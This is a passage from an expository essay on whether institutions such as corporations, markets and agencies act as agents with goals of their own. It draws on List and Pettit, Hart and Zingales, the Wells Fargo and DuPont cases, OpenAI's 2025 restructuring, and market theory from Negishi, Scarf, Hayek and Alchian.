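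List and Pettit similarly argue that an agent can bear responsibility if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options and controls which one it takes. A company could meet these conditions by, for example, giving a safety committee good evidence and the power to stop production. They also give a practical reason for blaming groups. If nobody did, people could set up an organization to do something harmful and arrange the work so that no individual bore much of the blame.

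In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List extends this reasoning to machines. Companies and AI systems are both non-human agents that pursue goals and affect society, so lawmakers face similar questions about who should be held responsible when either causes harm. He tentatively concludes that AI systems, like companies, could qualify as morally responsible agents under certain conditions, and could have limited rights and legal personhood. Companies already have some such rights, including the right to own property and to sue. For high-stakes uses, List thinks regulators should permit an autonomous AI system only if its engineers have made it capable of acting as a moral agent, or if someone else is made liable for its actions.

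In *Summary of Why Corporate Moral Agency Is a Fallacy*, a chapter of his 2015 book, David Rönnegard argues that a corporation can't bear moral responsibility in place of its members because it lacks autonomy, having no intentions independent of theirs. Companies could still be held accountable. In *Corporate Accountability. Not Moral Responsibility* (2024), Rönnegard proposes moving business ethics away from moral demands on companies and towards political philosophy and the rule of law. A court can order a company to compensate its victims because they need the money and the order may deter others, without supposing that the company is guilty of anything.

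Rönnegard's view allows for much of what List and Pettit want from corporate responsibility. Fines and compensation can discourage people from hiding behind an organization, whether or not it is a moral agent. But Rönnegard has to give up the idea that an institution can deserve resentment or owe a sincere apology. Victims often seem to want such an apology, though they may be satisfied if the people in charge admit what happened.

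### Looking for a goal of its own

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* applies AI theory to this question. A **utility function** gives every possible outcome a score, and mathematicians have proved that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways will act as though it were maximizing its expected score. The article points out that neither companies nor the people in them meet these conditions. A company also has no representation of a utility function that it could consult or protect. Its executives work toward different goals, and one of them may turn down a profitable deal because he fears being sued.

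But people have preferences without having utility functions, so this shows only that a company isn't a single-minded maximizer. Arbital's stronger objection to the idea of an independent goal is that companies seldom act in a unified way against the personal, non-financial interests of all their executives, directors, employees and shareholders. Even the people in a tobacco company would object to being turned into paperclips. Arbital doesn't count cases, but the objection suggests checking whether an institution's supposed goal ever differs from what its powerful members want. If the goal always matches what some powerful member wants, there is little reason to attribute it to the institution as well.

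The easiest test is whether a goal survives a complete change of staff. DuPont used PFOA for 62 years, longer than almost any career. The psychologists Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell staged a complete turnover in a laboratory in 1961. They asked people in a dark room to estimate how far a point of light moved. The light was still, but a still light seems to drift in the dark. Some participants were stooges who gave very high estimates, and the others followed them. Jacobs and Campbell then replaced the participants one at a time, starting with the stooges. Traces of the high estimates lasted for four or five generations of newcomers after the last stooge had left, and then faded.

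The estimates were a shared belief rather than a goal, and nobody gained by keeping them up, which may be why they faded. DuPont's use of PFOA had more to sustain it, because each new group of executives had the same profits to protect. Institutions like DuPont therefore pass the turnover test, but this shows only that the goal didn't belong to particular people. It may still belong to whoever holds certain jobs or shares at the time.

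A better sign would be an institution that resists closure when all its members would gain from closing it. Many institutions resist closure, but usually somebody inside has something to lose. President Franklin Roosevelt founded the charity now called the March of Dimes in 1938 to fight polio. When a vaccine succeeded in 1955, the charity could have disbanded, but it took up birth defects instead. Its staff had obvious reasons to want that, and there was plenty of useful work left to do. Shares in closed-end funds, a kind of investment fund, often trade for less than the funds' investments are worth, so shareholders would make money if the fund sold everything and closed. The managers, who would lose their fees, often oppose this.

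An institution usually closes without resistance when its owners and managers all want it to. For example, a couple who own a small solvent company can wind it up when they retire, pay its debts and keep what remains. British law has a standard procedure for this.

The most striking evidence that an institution has preferences of its own would be that it acted against the interests of everyone in it. But a disaster for all the members is weak evidence unless the institution keeps going when they can see that they would be better off stopping. When Enron collapsed, employees lost their jobs and often their retirement savings, shareholders lost almost everything, and several executives went to prison. Yet the executives had expected the fraud to make them rich, and for a while it did.

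Groups commonly do small things that none of their members want to do. Many offices hold a weekly meeting that everyone would rather skip, and each person goes because the others do. In *The Abilene Paradox* (1974), the management scholar Jerry Harvey described a family who drove about 50 miles through the Texas heat to eat a bad dinner. They discovered afterwards that none of them had wanted to go, and that each had agreed because the others seemed keen. Harvey thought that organizations often make the same mistake. But the mistake ends as soon as people tell each other what they want, whereas a real goal of the institution should persist even after its members learn that none of them shares it. If the members all said they wanted to cancel the weekly meeting and then couldn't, that would be much better evidence that the institution had a preference of its own.

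It is hard to find a large institution that clearly passes this last test. That might be because institutions can't form such goals, or because members would leave one that did, unless it could stop them. The available evidence suggests that an institution's goals can be independent of any particular person but rarely, if ever, of everyone with a stake in it. For example, sacking DuPont's executives would probably not have been enough to end its use of PFOA while the profits remained, but there was always somebody who wanted those profits.

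### Would closing a company wrong it?

Even an institution with a final goal might have no interests that matter for their own sake. Many philosophers think that only a being with experiences, such as pleasure or pain, has such interests. List distinguishes experience from awareness, by which he means holding information and being able to use it. The FBI can be aware of a fact in an investigation because it can report the fact and act on it, but this does not settle whether the FBI experiences anything.

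List argues that an institution probably isn't conscious, drawing on integrated information theory. According to this theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts work as a unified whole and affect one another in ways they couldn't separately. When two systems overlap, as a company and an employee do, only the more integrated one is conscious. The cells in an employee's brain are far more tightly connected than colleagues who exchange a few dozen e-mails a day, so the theory implies that the employee is conscious and the company isn't. List calls the argument tentative because the theory is controversial.

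List was replying to the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who argued in 2015 that if materialism (the view that everything, including the mind, is physical) is true, the United States is probably conscious. Schwitzgebel reasoned that any materialist standard loose enough to include small mammals and intelligent aliens would probably include the United States too, since its people exchange huge amounts of information and respond together to what happens around them. One could instead conclude from the same reasoning that the standards are too loose. Intuition doesn't help much either. List cites a 2007 study by Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz, who found that people were much readier to say that a group intends something than that it feels something, but he also cites a later study suggesting that this intuition varies between cultures.

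If institutions have no experiences, it is easier to explain why responsible companies shouldn't have all the rights of responsible people. Some critics of corporate moral agency argue that if companies were autonomous and capable of moral judgment, a democracy would have to let them vote. List can answer that a company's rights should depend on how well they serve human beings. Letting a company own its delivery vans is useful to its customers and staff, while giving it a vote would mostly give extra power to whoever runs it. A government that dissolved a harmful company would owe the company nothing, though it might still owe something to its pensioners and apprentices.

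## Whose interests does a harmful institution serve?

If someone connected with an institution nearly always wants what it pursues, a harmful institution might simply be a tool of the people who profit from the harm. Explaining a particular case this way requires identifying people who gained from the harm, or expected to, and had the power to stop it. The second condition matters because almost every disaster benefits somebody. Lawyers, for example, earned a great deal from the PFOA lawsuits, though they had no part in putting the chemical in the river.

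### Shareholders

A harmful company does not always serve its shareholders' interests. Managers are supposed to work for the shareholders, who own the company, and usually try to do so by raising the share price. But a shareholder also drinks water, buys things and often owns shares in other companies, so she can end up worse off even when the price rises.

A company's managers can raise the value of a shareholder's stock while harming her in other ways. Suppose a retired nurse owns 100 of a company's million shares. The company saves $20 million by dumping waste, which adds about $2,000 to the value of her shares, but the waste gets into her well and she has to spend $15,000 on a new water supply. Or suppose the company sells her a hearing aid that takes only its own batteries, then triples their price. She pays the whole increase as a customer and gets back a ten-thousandth of the extra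 profit as a shareholder. Or suppose she has $10,000 in this company and $10,000 in its main competitor. If the company drives the competitor into bankruptcy and its own shares rise by 40%, she gains $4,000 and loses $10,000.

Someone who owned a tenth of the company and lived in another state would see it differently, because the dumping would make him $2 million richer. So these examples narrow the tool view without refuting it. Shareholders have no single interest, and those who gain most from a harm are likely to own a lot of the company and have little other contact with it.

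Shareholders may also care about others. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, the economists Hart and Zingales (2017) point out that people pay extra for electric cars and free-range chicken, and ask why the same people would want their companies to ignore such concerns. Friedman argued that companies should make money and leave individuals to spend it on good causes. Hart and Zingales accept this for charity, since shareholders could give away $50 million themselves just as well as their company could.

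Milton Friedman argued that companies should maximize profit and let shareholders spend their own money on social causes. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales think this argument fails when profit and damage are inseparable, meaning that the company produces both together and individuals can't undo the damage as cheaply as the company could avoid it. They give the example of Walmart selling high-capacity ammunition magazines. A shareholder worried about mass shootings could spend her dividends on gun control campaigns, but it might be more efficient for Walmart to stop selling the magazines. In such cases, maximizing share value doesn't maximize shareholder welfare, provided that shareholders care about the harm and the law hasn't already made the company pay for it.

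In their model, a company chooses between a clean method with profit C and a dirty one with profit D, which also does damage H to outsiders. Each shareholder gives that damage a weight λ, from 0 if she ignores it to 1 if she counts a dollar of harm to strangers as heavily as a dollar of profit. She votes for the clean method if

C > D − λH

Suppose the clean method earns $100, and the dirty one earns $150 but does $60 of damage. The clean method is better for society, because the dirty one's net benefit is only $90. But a shareholder will vote for the clean method only if she values a dollar of harm to others at more than about 83 cents, and few people care that much about strangers. Cheap precautions require much less sympathy. On Shapira and Zingales's figures for DuPont, if the incinerator had prevented half the harm, any shareholder who valued a dollar of harm to the neighbours at more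 than about ten cents would have voted for it.

Even shareholders who would vote for the clean method may sell the company to someone who will use the dirty one. Suppose a company is worth $100 million if it uses the clean method and $150 million if it uses the dirty one. A buyer who cares only about money offers to buy any shares at a $120 million valuation, and says that if he gets a majority, he will force out the remaining shareholders at a $110 million valuation. A small shareholder knows that her decision almost certainly won't affect the outcome. If the bid succeeds, she does better by having sold, and if it fails, she can buy her shares back for less. So she sells, and so do the others, for much the same reason that people in groups of eight let the mice die.

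A kind buyer has no such opportunity, because he would have to pay $150 million for a company worth $100 million once he cleaned it up. Hart and Zingales call this tendency the **amoral drift**. They acknowledge that American law now makes such takeovers difficult, but they think the drift may continue because directors and fund managers wrongly believe they have a legal duty to maximize share value.

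#### Letting them vote

Hart and Zingales would let shareholders vote on the broad outlines of company policy. If the shareholders care only about money, they will vote for profit and nothing changes. Friedman worried that executives would spend other people's money on their own favourite causes. Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn’t Maximize Only Profits* explains that a vote answers this worry because managers would no longer choose the cause alone.

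American rules have long made such votes hard to hold. In 1951 a federal court let Greyhound keep a proposal to desegregate its buses off the shareholders' ballot. *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) describes a dramatic recent increase in shareholder pressure on environmental and social issues, including pressure for measures that may lower the share price.

Some objections to voting are practical. Shareholders might waste managers' time with frivolous proposals, so Hart and Zingales suggest requiring the support of perhaps 5% of the shares before a vote. Managers might campaign with company money, but by-laws could restrict this. Finding out what the ultimate owners want is harder. When Friedman wrote in 1970, households directly held 80% of publicly traded American shares, but by the time of the 2017 article they held 27%, and institutions such as pension funds held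 60%. A fund manager who thinks only returns matter may vote for pollution on behalf of thousands of savers who would have voted against it. Hart and Zingales suggest that funds poll their investors, or announce in advance how they will vote on particular issues and let savers choose between them.

Hart and Zingales take more seriously the objection that votes can fail to produce a consistent ranking, as with the three residents and their empty plot. They concede that if shareholders' social views differ enough, maximizing share value might be the best workable goal, though they have seen no evidence that it is.

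The people with the most at stake have no vote unless they own shares. The neighbours of a chemical plant, for example, would have to rely on the sympathy of distant investors, whose votes count in proportion to their wealth. Shareholder voting could therefore bring a company closer to what its owners want (direct alignment) and still leave it badly aligned with everyone else.

### Wells Fargo's false accounts

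The harm done by the American bank Wells Fargo is hard to reconcile with the view that companies always serve their owners. For years the bank's employees opened accounts and issued credit cards that customers hadn't asked for. In 2016 regulators counted about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit cards that customers might not have authorized, which together had brought in only about $2.4 million in fees. The bank later raised its estimate of the total to about 3.5 million accounts.

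Wells Fargo wanted each customer to hold as many of its products as possible, and according to House Committee on Financial Services staff, the average reached almost six. *The Wells Fargo Cross-Selling Scandal* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) describes how branch managers received quotas for the number and type of products sold. If a branch missed its target, the bank added the shortfall to the next day's target. A branch with a daily quota of 30 products that sold 25 on Monday would need to sell 35 on Tuesday, and if it sold 25 again, 40 on Wednesday. Before long, employees would be tempted to open a savings account for someone who had only come in to cash a cheque.

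This was target gaming of the kind that English hospitals practised, and an ordinary statistic should have revealed it. People who want a new account usually put money in it. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the bank's independent directors, found that the share of new checking and savings accounts with more than a trivial deposit fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. It exceeded 95% by 2016, after the bank had eased its targets and paid more attention to the problem. Customers can have other reasons for leaving an account empty, but those reasons are very unlikely to have become more common as the targets rose and less common as they eased.

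#### Who gained

The owners did badly in the end. According to Mondaq, the bank agreed in September 2016 to pay $185 million in penalties, plus refunds. The penalties alone were more than 75 times the fees in the regulators' count. In 2020 it paid another $3 billion to settle federal criminal and civil investigations into its sales practices. The Federal Reserve also barred it from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, a restriction that lasted until 2025.

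Comparing the penalties with the fees makes this look like a worse bargain than it was, because the same pressure also led staff to sell products that customers did want. The directors found that leaders of the retail division tolerated low-quality accounts partly because they feared stricter checks would also reduce genuine sales. Investors also liked the rising number of products per customer. An investor who sold her shares in 2015 may have profited from the sales system at the expense of whoever bought them.

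Ordinary employees gained little. Personal bankers could earn bonuses of up to 15–20% of their salary, and tellers up to 3%. Employees who had broken the rules blamed the pressure to meet sales targets more often than the bonuses, and many feared they would be fired if they missed a target. About 5,300 lost their jobs for breaking the sales rules. Their bosses tended to treat each case as one bad employee, so they did not have to ask why there were so many cases.

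The executives did much better while the sales practices lasted. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the retail division, later lost about $66 million in shares and options. Altogether the bank took back or cancelled more than $180 million of pay, which shows how much senior people had to protect. Tolstedt also had the power to change the sales goals. In May 2015 she told some board members that the bank had dismissed 230 people over sales practices, according to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*. The directors learned the full number only from the 2016 settlements.

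The tool view therefore fits Wells Fargo reasonably well if the bank was a tool of its executives. This could be true even if Tolstedt did not want false accounts, as long as she wanted high sales and disliked hearing what they involved. The directors thought she had probably withheld the figures so that she could deal with the problem in her own way, although she declined to be interviewed. The directors were also investigating a bank they were supposed to oversee, and Bloxham (2017) harshly criticized the result in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*.

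### Customers, workers and officials

Wells Fargo's customers were its victims, but customers can also gain from harm to other people. If every maker of frying pans saves money by polluting, competition will push down the price of pans, and much of the saving will go to the people who buy them. Those buyers have little control over the companies, and few of them know how the pans are made.

Workers can have more to lose than the owners if the harm stops. Suppose a factory can make a pan for $6 with a dirty method or $8 with a clean one. At a price of $10, switching to the clean method costs the owners $2 a pan. If competition cuts the price to $7, the clean method would lose money and the factory would have to close, but the owners would give up only the $1 a pan they earn with the dirty method. Hart and Zingales infer that fierce competition can make shareholders more willing to vote for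 the clean method, though they acknowledge that their model leaves out what workers and managers lose when a company closes. The owners might then accept closure while the staff, who seldom chose the dirty method, fight to keep the factory open to protect their wages.

In a government agency, taxpayers are the closest thing to owners, and Robodebt lost them money. Ministers could take credit for the expected savings long before anyone could check them, and officials could please ministers by promising savings. Some of the officials who might later have stopped it probably gained only by avoiding having to admit a mistake. Even a small private benefit like this can keep a serious harm going if the person who benefits doesn't suffer any of the harm.

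### A purpose other than profit

Companies may do harm because they exist to make money. Hart and Zingales doubted that founders could change this much by writing a different purpose into the company's charter, because a mission is hard to state clearly without making it too rigid, and American courts seldom overrule a board's business judgment. They were more interested in the idea of giving a charitable foundation a large block of shares, as at the Danish brewer Carlsberg.

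OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control, with a cap on what investors could earn. In October 2025 that business became a **public benefit corporation**, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as the shareholders' money. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

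The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the change in return for conditions. The table lists the conditions given in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in the agreement published by the California Attorney General (2025), along with details from OpenAI.

| Party | Main rights and duties |
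|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints the company's directors and can remove them; received 26% of the shares, and gets more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years |
| The Foundation's safety committee | Can stop the release of a model |
| The company's directors | May consider only the mission in decisions about safety and security; otherwise also consider shareholders |
| Microsoft, other investors and staff | Hold the remaining shares, without the old cap on returns |
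| Delaware's attorney general | Receives advance notice of significant changes in governance |

JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* says that only the Foundation can remove directors. The campaigners at Not For Private Gain, who had opposed the original plan, read the documents as saying that only the Foundation can hire directors but that others can also fire them.

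#### For and against the new structure

OpenAI describes the arrangement as the strongest mission-focused governance in its industry. It also argues that the Foundation will have more money for good works if the company prospers. Not For Private Gain still considered the outcome contrary to the charitable mission, but much better than the original proposal, mainly because of the safety rules. This praise is more persuasive than OpenAI's because it comes from opponents.

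Some critics object mainly that the nonprofit got too little for what it gave up. Under the old cap, it stood to receive most of the money if OpenAI became enormously valuable. The blogger thezvi estimates in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the change moved hundreds of billions of dollars from the nonprofit to investors. This estimate depends heavily on how valuable OpenAI becomes, and on whether investors would have kept funding its growth under the cap. The Foundation's right to extra shares might make up some of the difference, but Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* notes that OpenAI hasn't said how many it would get.

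Others doubt that the Foundation will use its power. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try once, in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. It had the legal right to remove him, but most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within days he was back and most of the board had gone.

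The Foundation's stake also gives it a financial reason not to stop a release. If stopping one cut the company's value by a tenth, the Foundation's shares would lose a tenth of their value too. O'Reilly makes the same complaint about directors' stock options, though here the money would go to charity. The same people may serve on both boards. Delaware required only that at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the head of the safety committee, be off the company's board within a year.

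The duty to consider only the mission is also limited to questions of safety. It plainly covers whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but probably not who can afford the model or who gets the profits if it replaces a million clerks, although both affect whether AI "benefits all of humanity". On those questions the directors may also consider the shareholders, who are much more likely than the public to complain.

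#### The lawsuits

Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued it for abandoning its charitable purpose. He asked for as much as $134 billion, to be paid to OpenAI's charitable arm, according to Fortune (2026). Musk also had interests of his own. He runs a competing AI company, and in 2018 he proposed taking control of OpenAI himself, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

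On 18 May 2026, a jury in Oakland, California, took about two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

Musk said he would appeal, but he had not yet done so, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), which follows the case past early August, because the judge had not entered the separate final judgment he had asked for. The rest of the case, including his antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims, went to a mediator in July while the litigation continued. In a separate suit in Texas, Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of illegally shutting out competing chatbots. The judge has set a jury trial for 15 March 2027, according to Infobae's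 *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026). That suit is about competition, so it won't settle whether OpenAI kept to its mission either.

A written purpose gives some people the right to object on the public's behalf. At OpenAI those people are mainly the Foundation's directors and two attorneys general, and the public can't replace the directors if they don't object. The structure is too new for anyone to know how often the directors will choose the mission when it is expensive.

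### When nobody in charge gains

The tool view best explains cases like DuPont, where the people who could have stopped the harm were protecting large profits. It also explains Wells Fargo, if one looks at the executives' pay rather than the owners' final losses. It explains Robodebt less well, because the people who could have stopped the scheme gained so little compared with the harm it did.

If any small benefit counts as profit, the view that someone profits from an institution's harm fits every case and can't explain why a particular harm happened. In Jackall's study, the managers who patched the coke ovens each gained a year without trouble, and someone presumably made money selling them the patches. But the chief executive, who could have paid for a proper repair, was left with a far larger bill.

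In other cases, such as the toy trains and the two trawler companies, nobody in charge wanted the result. The threat of losing $66 million might make an executive in Tolstedt's position examine her sales figures more closely. It would not help the toy company, whose manager needed information, or the trawler companies, whose owners needed an enforceable agreement.

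## Is the market an optimizer, and what does it optimize?

Competition between the two trawler companies emptied the fishing ground, though nobody at either company wanted that. Competition among farmers, millers and bakers fills a city's shops with bread every morning without anyone planning it. Such results can make the market itself look like an optimizer. Economists have worked out what an ideal market would maximize, but real markets only partly meet the conditions for that ideal.

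### What an ideal market maximizes

An allocation of goods is **Pareto efficient** if nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. If two children each hold the other's favourite sandwich, the allocation is inefficient, because a swap would make both better off. If one child holds both sandwiches and wants to eat both, the allocation is efficient no matter how hungry the other child is, because giving one up would make the first child worse off.

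According to the **first welfare theorem**, voluntary trade in an ideal market leads to a Pareto efficient result. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists the conditions. The market must be complete, meaning that people can trade everything that matters to them, including future goods and effects on third parties. It must also be perfectly competitive, so that trading costs nothing, everyone has the same information and nobody has the power to set prices.

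The proof is short if we leave out production. Suppose everyone has bought the best combination of goods they can afford, and that the same goods could be shared out differently so that Maria is better off and nobody is worse off. Maria's new goods must cost more than she can spend, or she would have bought them already. Everyone else's new goods must cost at least as much as their old ones, or they could have bought the new goods and had money left for a little more. The new allocation would then cost more in total than the old one. But the same goods at the same prices must cost the same in total, so no such allocation can exist.

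Many allocations are efficient, and the theorem doesn't distinguish between them. The Japanese economist Takashi Negishi found a way to describe the one that a market reaches. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices and purchases at which supply matches demand. Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, proved that it maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's utility:

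α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

Here U₁ is the first person's utility, a number for how well her purchases satisfy her preferences, and α₁ is the weight on it. Each person's weight is inversely proportional to her marginal utility of income, the extra utility she would get from one more dollar.

To see why, call the extra utility a person gets from one more dollar m. A shopper buys bread until a $3 loaf adds just 3m to her utility, since otherwise she would do better to spend her money differently. If we divide each person's utility by her own m, a loaf adds 3 for every shopper. Moving a loaf from one shopper to another then leaves the total unchanged, and no small rearrangement can raise it. Negishi also assumed that people get no more from each additional unit of a good than from the one before, which rules out larger improvements.

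An extra dollar usually matters less to someone who already has a lot of them, so richer people get larger weights. Economists often assume that utility is the logarithm of wealth, so every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. Someone with w dollars then gains 1/w from one more dollar, and her weight is w. A person with nothing to spend or sell has a weight of zero. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2016) describes this weighting as "one dollar, one vote".

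#### The cream and the medicine

Suppose a shop has one dose left of a rare plant extract. Rose, who has $1 million, wants it for a skin cream and would pay up to $500. Paul, who has $1,000, needs it for a medicine and would pay up to $350. Rose gets the extract, and the result is Pareto efficient. Giving it to Paul would make her worse off, because the most he would pay her is less than the $500 it is worth to her.

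On the logarithmic scale, Paul would give up about 860 times as much utility as Rose to get the extract, so the medicine must be worth about 860 times as much to him as the cream is to her. But Rose's utility has 1,000 times the weight of Paul's, so the extract goes into the cream.

If Paul had owned the extract from the start, he would have kept it, because he would have needed about $540 to make up for going without his medicine and Rose would have offered only $500. That result is efficient too, so what the market maximizes depends on who owned what before anyone traded. Argenziano and Gilboa conclude that markets take inequality as given rather than create it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the converse, the second welfare theorem. For any final distribution a society wants, there is some initial distribution from which an ideal market would produce it. A government that wanted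 Paul to have his medicine could give him enough money to outbid Rose.

Under the usual assumptions, every efficient allocation maximizes some weighted sum of people's utilities, so Negishi's result that a market maximizes one adds little to saying that the market is efficient. Economists work out the weights from the allocation the market reaches, and the weights also depend on how economists measure utility, because doubling the numbers assigned to one person's utility would halve that person's weight. Comparing people requires a common unit, and Argenziano and Gilboa suggest the smallest difference a person can notice. By that measure, an extra dollar matters more to a starving person, who would notice the food it buys, than to someone who spends $500 a day and would hardly notice $501.

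Negishi used the weights only to prove that an equilibrium exists. He began with arbitrary weights, found the allocation that maximized the weighted sum, and then raised the weight of anyone whose goods cost less than her income. He showed that some set of weights needs no further adjustment. Economists later used such weights to evaluate climate policies, partly because equal weights would have implied large immediate transfers from rich regions to poor ones. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that even if such transfers are impossible, economists should count a policy's effects on everyone's utility equally. With Negishi's weights, a flood in a poor country would count for less than a small inconvenience in a rich one.

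### How prices pass on knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought this kind of mathematics missed the main problem, because it starts from a list of everyone's preferences and resources, which nobody has. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that much of the knowledge an economy needs is local and short-lived. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is idle this week. A planning office can't easily collect such facts, because turning them into statistics lumps together things that differ in important ways.

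Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without sharing it. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce because a source has dried up or someone has found a new use for it. The price rises, and a canner a thousand miles away uses less tin without knowing which happened. Demand then grows for tin's substitutes, and for the substitutes for those. Tens of thousands of people adjust, though perhaps only a handful know the cause.

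The best reason to call the market an optimizer is probably that people try out many small changes, and prices help them find the ones that save scarce materials. Hayek thought it remarkable that people "move in the right direction", though he didn't claim that the result is perfect.

But a price leaves out the reasons behind it, including some that buyers would care about. A shopper who sees a cheap frying pan can't tell whether its maker bought a better machine or stopped treating its waste. The owner of the plant extract can't tell from offers of $500 and $350 which buyer is ill.

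### Where the comparison fails

The first welfare theorem allows for pollution only if people can trade in it. DuPont's neighbours would have needed to know what PFOA was and have the right to refuse it in their wells or charge for it. Without such a market, the company faced no price for using their water. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that people can't fully trade some things they value, such as fair treatment or the care of their own children.

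Market power also prevents efficient results. Suppose one company makes a drug for $10 a dose. A hundred patients would pay up to $100 for it, and another hundred would pay up to $40. The company earns $9,000 if it charges everyone $100 and $6,000 if it charges everyone $40, so it charges $100 and the second group goes without. Unlike Paul's loss of the extract, this is inefficient, because the company and those patients could all gain from a sale at a price between $10 and $40.

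#### Prices that go in circles

Even a competitive market without externalities may never reach the equilibrium that the theorem describes. *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium* (Scarf, 1960) gives an example with three people and three goods. If the goods are foods, each person owns one unit of one food and wants to eat two foods in equal amounts.

| | Owns | Wants in equal amounts |
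|---|---|---|
| Dora | Bread | Bread and butter |
| Emil | Butter | Butter and jam |
| Fay | Jam | Jam and bread |

Scarf assumed that a price rises when people want more of a good than there is and falls when they want less, at a speed proportional to the gap. Supply equals demand for all three foods only when their prices are equal.

Suppose bread starts at $2, while butter and jam cost $1 each. Dora's bread makes her rich, and she wants a lot of butter, so the price of butter rises. Fay can't afford much bread, so she offers most of her jam for sale, and the price of jam falls. Only bread is overpriced, yet its price doesn't change at first. It soon starts to fall, but by the time it reaches $1, butter costs $2. Later jam costs $2, then bread does again, and the cycle repeats forever.

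To prove that the prices never settle, Scarf found two quantities that stay constant as the prices change. The squares of the three prices always add up to 6, and the three prices multiply to 2. Three equal prices whose squares add up to 6 would multiply to about 2.8, so the prices can never become equal.

Scarf found similar cycles in less extreme examples and thought that instability was fairly common. He also noted that prices do settle if there are only two goods, or if a rise in the price of any good makes people want more of all the others. Bread and butter break the second condition, because people eat them together. He allowed that his rule for price changes might be wrong, since it ignores saving and interest, or that real people's tastes might not vary so awkwardly.

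Real traders follow no such rule, but they can produce the same cycles. Anderson and colleagues (2004), in *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium*, set up Scarf's economy as a laboratory auction. Average prices cycled in the direction his model predicted, and they converged in the versions where it predicted convergence. Goeree and Lindsay (2016) repeated the experiments with the same result, and found that the instability made trade less efficient and divided the gains less equally. The experimenters chose a setting in which theory predicted cycles, so the results don't show how common such cycles are in real markets. Kumar and Shubik (2004), in *Variations on the Theme of Scarf's Counter-Example*, showed that the same equilibrium can be unstable under one way of adjusting prices and stable under another.

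#### No plan and no stored goal

An engineer who dislikes how a route planner ranks roads can edit the ranking, but a market contains no ranking to edit. Shoppers and firms have goals, but none of them is trying to maximize Negishi's weighted sum, and the weights change whenever somebody inherits a fortune or goes bankrupt. A government that dislikes the market's results has to change who owns what, what it taxes or what it allows.

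The market therefore only partly fits the definition of an optimizer. People in it search among options, and if prices settle under the right conditions, the outcome maximizes a measure that favours the rich. But prices may not settle, the conditions never hold completely, and the measure changes with the distribution of wealth.

### Which firms survive

Prices help firms decide what to make and how to make it. Competition also removes some firms, and this process can work even if nobody in the firms responds sensibly to prices.

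In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the American economist Armen Alchian argued that firms that make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their managers intended. This was his answer to a common complaint about economics, that real managers don't know enough to maximize profit. He thought they didn't need to know. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Before long, only the cars on that road are still moving, and their drivers seem to have planned well although they were lucky.

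Selection of this kind can make an industry harmful even if nobody in it intends harm. Suppose five of twenty pan makers dump their waste because their owners have never thought about it, and this saves them $2 a pan. If the price falls far enough, the other fifteen go out of business. A visitor would then find that every remaining pan maker pollutes, and might assume the owners do it out of greed.

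The tougher the competition, the more closely surviving firms resemble firms that maximize profit. According to Econlib's *Armen A. Alchian*, Alchian concluded that survivors come close to maximum profit, by luck or by design. His article supports a weaker conclusion, because a firm needs only positive profits to survive and competes with actual rivals rather than perfect ones. In a race, he wrote, the fastest wins "even if all the competitors loaf". Both readings have supporters. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists and economists who defend the assumption that firms maximize profit both admire the article.

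Alchian also warned against reading too much into survival. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins until the players in each pair are level again. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. So a company that has lasted a century may have been clever or ruthless, but it may also have been one of a few lucky survivors among very many companies.

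### Meditations on Moloch

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), Scott Alexander, the blogger who had doubts about Chiang's essay, drew a much darker conclusion about competition. The title refers to Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, in which Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, stands for a cruel society. The essay describes **multipolar traps**, in which several competitors want more of something, such as profit. One of them finds she can get more by giving up something else she values, such as clean water or time with her children. The others have to do the same or fall behind. Eventually they have all given it up, and none of them is ahead.

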